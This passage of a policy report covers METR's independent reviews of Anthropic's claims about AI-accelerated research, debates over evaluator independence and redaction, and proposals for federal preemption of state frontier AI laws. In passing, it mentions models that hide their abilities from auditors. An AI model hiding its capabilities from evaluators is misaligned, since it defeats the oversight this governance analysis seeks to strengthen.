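An auditor who could only answer "agree" or "disagree" would have recorded that METR agreed. Readers would have missed the main warning, that the reassuring conclusion may stop being true as the models improve.

In May, METR (2026) had similarly agreed with Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, but criticized some of the evidence. Part of that evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

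The embedded team then spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount.

The access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just under two and added that it was "plausible" the company had exceeded that factor overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading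 indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but only someone with the private version could see how close the estimate was to two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing does not prove that METR's review prompted the statement.

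Because METR had deeper access, Anthropic also had more to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. In October, by contrast, Anthropic had held a veto and redacted nothing, but METR had seen only a report Anthropic had written itself.

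### Shortages, dependence and ritual

Qualified evaluators are scarce. METR spent eleven weeks on one question at one company, and regulators and developers recruit from the same small group. Two writers of the guide *Trust but Verify* left for California's Office of Emergency Services and Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Better pay may help. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it had work for. But those auditors already knew how to measure pollution, and an accountant attracted by higher fees will not quickly learn to recognize a model that is hiding its abilities.

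Some critics doubt that the existing evaluators are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR was not, because it was too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research center with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

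Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its two critical reviews of the August report. Those reviews are decent evidence that METR will say things Anthropic would rather not hear. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the embedded assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, although it used free access to the company's models, mostly to analyze data. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. None of this resolves the problem of authority, because a developer that dislikes its evaluator's reports can end a voluntary arrangement. Gujarat took that choice away from companies, and a state could do the same by collecting fees from developers and assigning evaluators itself.

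A harder problem is that evaluators may have little to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove, and that there is no settled method for measuring the danger. Cotra worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation but wrote in a personal capacity. She wanted evaluators to spend less time certifying companies' claims and more time producing new evidence, as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as they can. Other researchers could then judge the risk for themselves and tell rigorous evaluators from overly friendly ones.

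This proposal fits badly with the November redactions. If outsiders cannot see most of the key evidence, they have to trust METR's judgment, which is what Cotra hoped to avoid. Officials bound by confidentiality could read the unredacted version, but they would need enough expertise to challenge it.

Audits can also become rituals, as Michael Power warned. Gujarat's old system came close, since plants bought cheap reports and the board filed them without relying on them. The experiment made the numbers on the existing form more accurate, without requiring a longer form or a new kind of report. For AI audits, the equivalent would be to recheck some of the auditor's work and to publish each verdict with the reasons for it.

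### What inspectors and penalties add

More honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat partly because the board punished polluters. If it had never acted on the reports, accurate ones would have given plants little reason to cut back. The board's records for the plants in the study link 8,627 inspections between 2008 and 2011 to 4,269 actions, ranging from warning letters to orders cutting off a plant's electricity. The board kept the harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants cut back the most.

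In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied records from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to policing themselves. These facilities were more likely to keep their commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could add to ordinary enforcement but not replace it.

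The study was observational, so the closely watched facilities may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, its findings suggest that raising SB 53's maximum fine would achieve less than inspecting companies. A company that makes a promise only to escape punishment has little reason to keep it unless regulators inspect the company regularly.

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the closest thing the United States has to an inspector of frontier models. CSIS reports that the center has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. These agreements are voluntary, as is early access under the executive order the White House issued in June 2026.

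In the United States, access to AI developers' internal information and authority over those developers mostly belong to different organizations. METR can read Anthropic's internal data but cannot fine the company or delay a release, while California's Attorney General can seek fines but has no inspectors inside a developer. From 2028, Illinois could bring access and authority closer together if its auditors see enough and its Attorney General acts on their findings.

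## Whether a single rule would help

Congress could give one federal agency both the kind of access METR has at Anthropic and the power to penalize developers. Some of the proposals before it would move in that direction and also override state AI laws. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption, and it is the remedy that critics of fragmentation propose most often. Congress can preempt state laws with or without setting a new standard to replace them. Governments can also keep their separate laws and recognize one another's, or agree on common technical standards.

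### Four remedies

If Congress preempts state laws with a new standard, a developer that now has to send summaries to three state offices might instead send one to a federal office. Preemption would remove overlap, divergence and any future conflict among state rules, though the EU's rules would still apply. It would also weaken the incentives for checkbox compliance that SB 53 created if the federal law let officials test models, but not if the law only required developers to write a safety framework and follow it.

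A federal standard can also be a minimum. The Center for American Progress gives the example of the Clean Air Act, which sets a baseline and leaves states some authority. A similar AI law would protect people in states that have none, but it would add another set of rules without removing any.

Preemption without a new standard cancels state duties or, if it is a moratorium, suspends them. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this is not inherently a bad idea. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 preempted state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services", and competition could replace much of what regulators had done because passengers can compare fares. Competition might not protect the victims of a pathogen that an AI model helped someone make, because they may never have been the developer's customers. Removing the state laws would end empty compliance with them, but also developers'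 duty under those laws to follow their own frameworks.

Under mutual recognition, each authority keeps its law but accepts compliance with another's. California might accept an incident report written for New York. This saves work even where the rules differ, but companies may choose the most lenient authority. When American bank regulators began taking turns examining banks, the banks' overhead fell, but supervision apparently became more lenient.

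Common technical standards give separate authorities the same definitions and tests. Faveri and colleagues count it as one form of "regulatory interoperability" when several countries write the same standard into their laws. Their case studies include NanoDefine, a project on standardizing nanomaterials, and one of their lessons is to establish definitions and measurement standards early. For AI, a standard could specify how hard evaluators must try to draw out a model's knowledge of pathogens. Developers could then run a single test for all jurisdictions, and a "low" risk rating would mean roughly the same thing at each company.

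| Remedy | Fragmentation it removes | Effect on checkbox compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Preemption with a new standard** | Overlap, divergence and conflict among states | Depends on what the new law requires and who checks |
| **Preemption without one** | The same, by removing the states' duties | Ends the state paperwork, along with the duty to follow a framework |
| **Mutual recognition** | Overlap, and much of the cost of divergence | Frees staff time, but may weaken enforcement |
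| **Common technical standards** | Divergence in definitions and tests | Can narrow the means-ends gap if the tests track real danger |

Of these four remedies, only common standards are aimed directly at the means-ends gap. They could also widen it, because if a standard test were bad, every authority would draw the wrong conclusions from it at once. None of the four fixes instability, since each begins with another change to the rules.

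In the earlier example, which used invented working hours, merging the three state laws saved a developer at most 300 of the 2,550 hours it spent complying with them and the EU's rules. If 90% of the work carried over, a federal law modeled on California's that left the state laws in place would raise the total to 2,700 hours. Full mutual recognition between the United States and the EU would save 750 hours.

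### From the moratorium to the bills of 2026

In the summer of 2025, Congress came close to passing a budget bill provision that would have blocked states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it after state attorneys general, consumer groups and legislators from both parties objected, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. House Republicans then tried and failed to add the moratorium to the annual defense bill.

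President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws", according to CSIS. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on what judges decide and how much the states need the money. Democrats in both chambers responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the order, according to Sen. Chris Murphy's office.

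On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for AI legislation that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "fifty discordant ones". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* quotes this passage with approval. Under the recommendations, states would keep their zoning powers over AI infrastructure and their rules for their own use of AI. The White House asked Congress to pass a law by the end of the year, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*.

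In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After seven weeks of comments, they introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the preemption and sharpened the auditing rules, and Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill. Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that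 the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The Senate's proposals go further in some respects. In September, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of some unsafe models, though companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws, but the senators had not published its text. Under one option, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

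Several other senators had their own plans. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Mark Warner's July bill would require government testing before deployment but make incident reporting voluntary, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*. Around the start of October, Warner joined fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim in trying to force a vote on a bill to create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department. That bill would require developers to share new models with the federal government before public release, Grube (2026) wrote in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*.

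On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for future legislation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write safety standards, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). Government and outside experts would also test models continually. None of the framework's six headline principles mentions preemption. A committee aide said the penalties were still to be worked out (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

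By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals, so the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois remained in force or due to take effect as scheduled. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, but says the new majority could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

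### How the states would accept a federal standard

The three states have already planned for a federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that each law lets a state agency designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that a developer can follow instead of certain state rules. The federal requirements generally have to be "substantially equivalent to, or more stringent than" the state's. A developer that chooses this option files a declaration, and the state then treats the developer as complying as long as it meets the federal requirements. If the developer stops meeting them, it violates state law.

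This is a one-way, optional form of mutual recognition. In California and New York it covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents, so a developer would still have to give those states its safety framework and its reports on new models. The Illinois clause also covers frameworks and audits. In all three states, officials decide what counts as equivalent.

The arrangement could give federal guidance more force than it has under federal law. If a state designated a voluntary federal reporting guide and a developer chose to follow it, the developer would violate state law by ignoring the guide. But companies could decline to use a system like the one in Warner's July bill, so a state might reasonably refuse to treat it as equivalent to a 72-hour deadline.

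The test compares one law with another without assessing whether either works. A federal rule that copied California's definition of an incident would pass, even though the Office of Emergency Services thought the Hugging Face attack fell outside that definition. If California later widened its definition, the federal rule might no longer be equivalent.

Morrison Foerster thinks the clauses could also help the state laws survive in court. Even when a federal law does not mention state laws, judges can find that it implicitly preempts them, for example because the two conflict. Judges have less reason to do so if the state already accepts the federal standard. The clauses offer no protection if Congress explicitly preempts the state laws.

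### Arguments for one national rule

The case for a national rule is strongest where a law affects how developers build a model. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, contrasts frontier AI with a California law on how farmers raise pigs, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2023. A pork producer can build separate pens for the Californian market, but training a separate model for California would be "a billion dollar undertaking". One state's preferences could therefore determine what people in the other 49 can use, although they did not elect that state's legislators.

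The existing state laws barely raise this problem, because developers can publish a framework or report an incident without changing the model. California's November proposals would raise it, since developers would probably have to change or withdraw the model nationwide if the state set baseline safety standards or ordered a shutdown.

Industry groups such as CCIA and the US Chamber of Commerce stress costs and uncertainty, as does the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato's Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Cantwell's framework, that a federal law must preempt state laws because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Kevin Frazier, also of Cato, warned that if states keep regulating out of fear, the country's AI hopes "will drown in red tape".

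The federal government also has expertise that the states lack. Cantwell's aide told Roll Call that testing whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon might require national security specialists. A state office would struggle to hire them or get access to classified information about weapons. This is a reason to have a federal testing agency, but such an agency could work alongside state laws.

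Anthropic and OpenAI have both favored more consistent rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the ten-year moratorium "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. He urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and plans to reduce risk before release. CSIS notes that Anthropic wrote its proposed transparency framework for use at the state, federal or international level and limited it to the largest developers. Those proposals mainly aimed to have some government require disclosure.

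OpenAI has emphasized the burden of separate state rules more. In 2025 it pushed for fewer state-level requirements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls. Its June 2026 blueprint proposes a form of "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the states' approach into federal law (Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Two months later OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The two requests are compatible if the company expects California's law to become the federal model. Both companies already publish safety frameworks, so a national rule based on those frameworks would place little extra burden on them and would bind competitors that have promised less.

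### Arguments for keeping state laws

CSIS also wants a national law eventually, but it regards the states as test beds whose experience should inform that law. The states tried a range of approaches, and the strictest bills failed while more modest ones passed. Those results show which rules companies and legislators would accept, but they provide little evidence about which rules reduce risk.

State experiments with frontier AI are also harder to learn from than the data-breach laws were, because people in Illinois and California use the same models from the same companies. If the Illinois audits make a developer more careful, Californians benefit too, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. They can still compare the information that each state's law produces. If an Illinois auditor found that a developer had skipped a test that its California documents said it had run,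 researchers would learn what California's law had missed.

Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argues that the fear of a regulatory patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality" because the leading states are increasingly setting de facto national standards. This is a fair description of the three frontier laws, but it is less accurate for the rules on automated decisions about jobs and loans.

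Many federal proposals resemble SB 53, so the criticism by Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* is especially relevant. It lists four missing features:

- Nobody systematically verifies that companies keep their commitments.
- No minimum standard applies to those commitments. Even a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model it has released does not have to reduce it.
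- No agency would have enough authority to update the rules.
- Officials have no emergency powers.

The third point is most relevant to preemption. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct its own law fairly easily, but Congress may take years to amend a statute even when most members agree on the change. A weakness that is tolerable in a state law could therefore last much longer in a federal one. The group would address this by letting a federal agency change which models and incidents the law covers.

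Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would allow federal preemption only in areas closely tied to national security, namely cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and only after Congress had enacted a "truly strong" framework. These are the main risks the state frontier laws cover, so even this limited preemption could displace much of those laws. In a coalition letter of September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked senators for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, with states free to add their own rules.

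### One weak rule or several

In theory, one weak rule ends duplication but leaves the same gaps everywhere, while several rules cost more but let governments compare results and correct mistakes. The three state laws currently have some of the disadvantages of both. Developers must file in each state, but the states share one definition of an incident, so the same event can fall outside all three laws.

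Replacing these laws with a federal copy would therefore save little work and lose little protection at first. The greater loss would come later, when the laws needed fixing. The gap in California's definition became apparent about seven months after SB 53 took effect, and by November state agencies had recommended wider reporting. Under a three-year preemption like the one in the June draft, California might have had to leave the fix to Congress.

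States do not always correct mistakes, though. California's wider reporting rule is still a proposal, and New York dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models before the ban applied. A federal law with mandatory audits, an expert testing agency and the power to block a release could easily be worth more than three disclosure laws. The choice depends less on the number of rules than on whether the federal law is stronger than what it replaces and whether anyone can update it.

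Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Developers could publish how many hours their safety researchers, as opposed to their lawyers, spend on each jurisdiction's requirements. The case for a single rule would be much stronger if state filings turned out to displace a lot of testing, if two states interpreted the same words in incompatible ways, or if one state required a developer to do something another prohibited.

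The case for keeping several rules would be stronger if a state audit found a problem that other authorities had missed, or if one state fixed a gap and others copied the fix. The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028. If Congress preempts them in 2027 without an equivalent replacement, nobody will learn what they would have found.

### International prospects

No American law can remove the differences between US and EU rules. Cantwell's sixth principle calls for US-led cooperation on common safety and security standards, and NIST's standards could be a starting point if European authorities accepted them. Mutual recognition would be harder because the European Commission would have to trust American audits, which California and New York do not yet require.

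On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", a broader political agreement that Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Burnham indicated such principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

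A compact on principles could reduce the number of reports a developer must file if it led to a shared definition of an incident and a common reporting form, but it would not do so by itself. The independent checks it calls for could do more to reduce checkbox compliance, provided that the governments signing it also gave the checkers access to the models.
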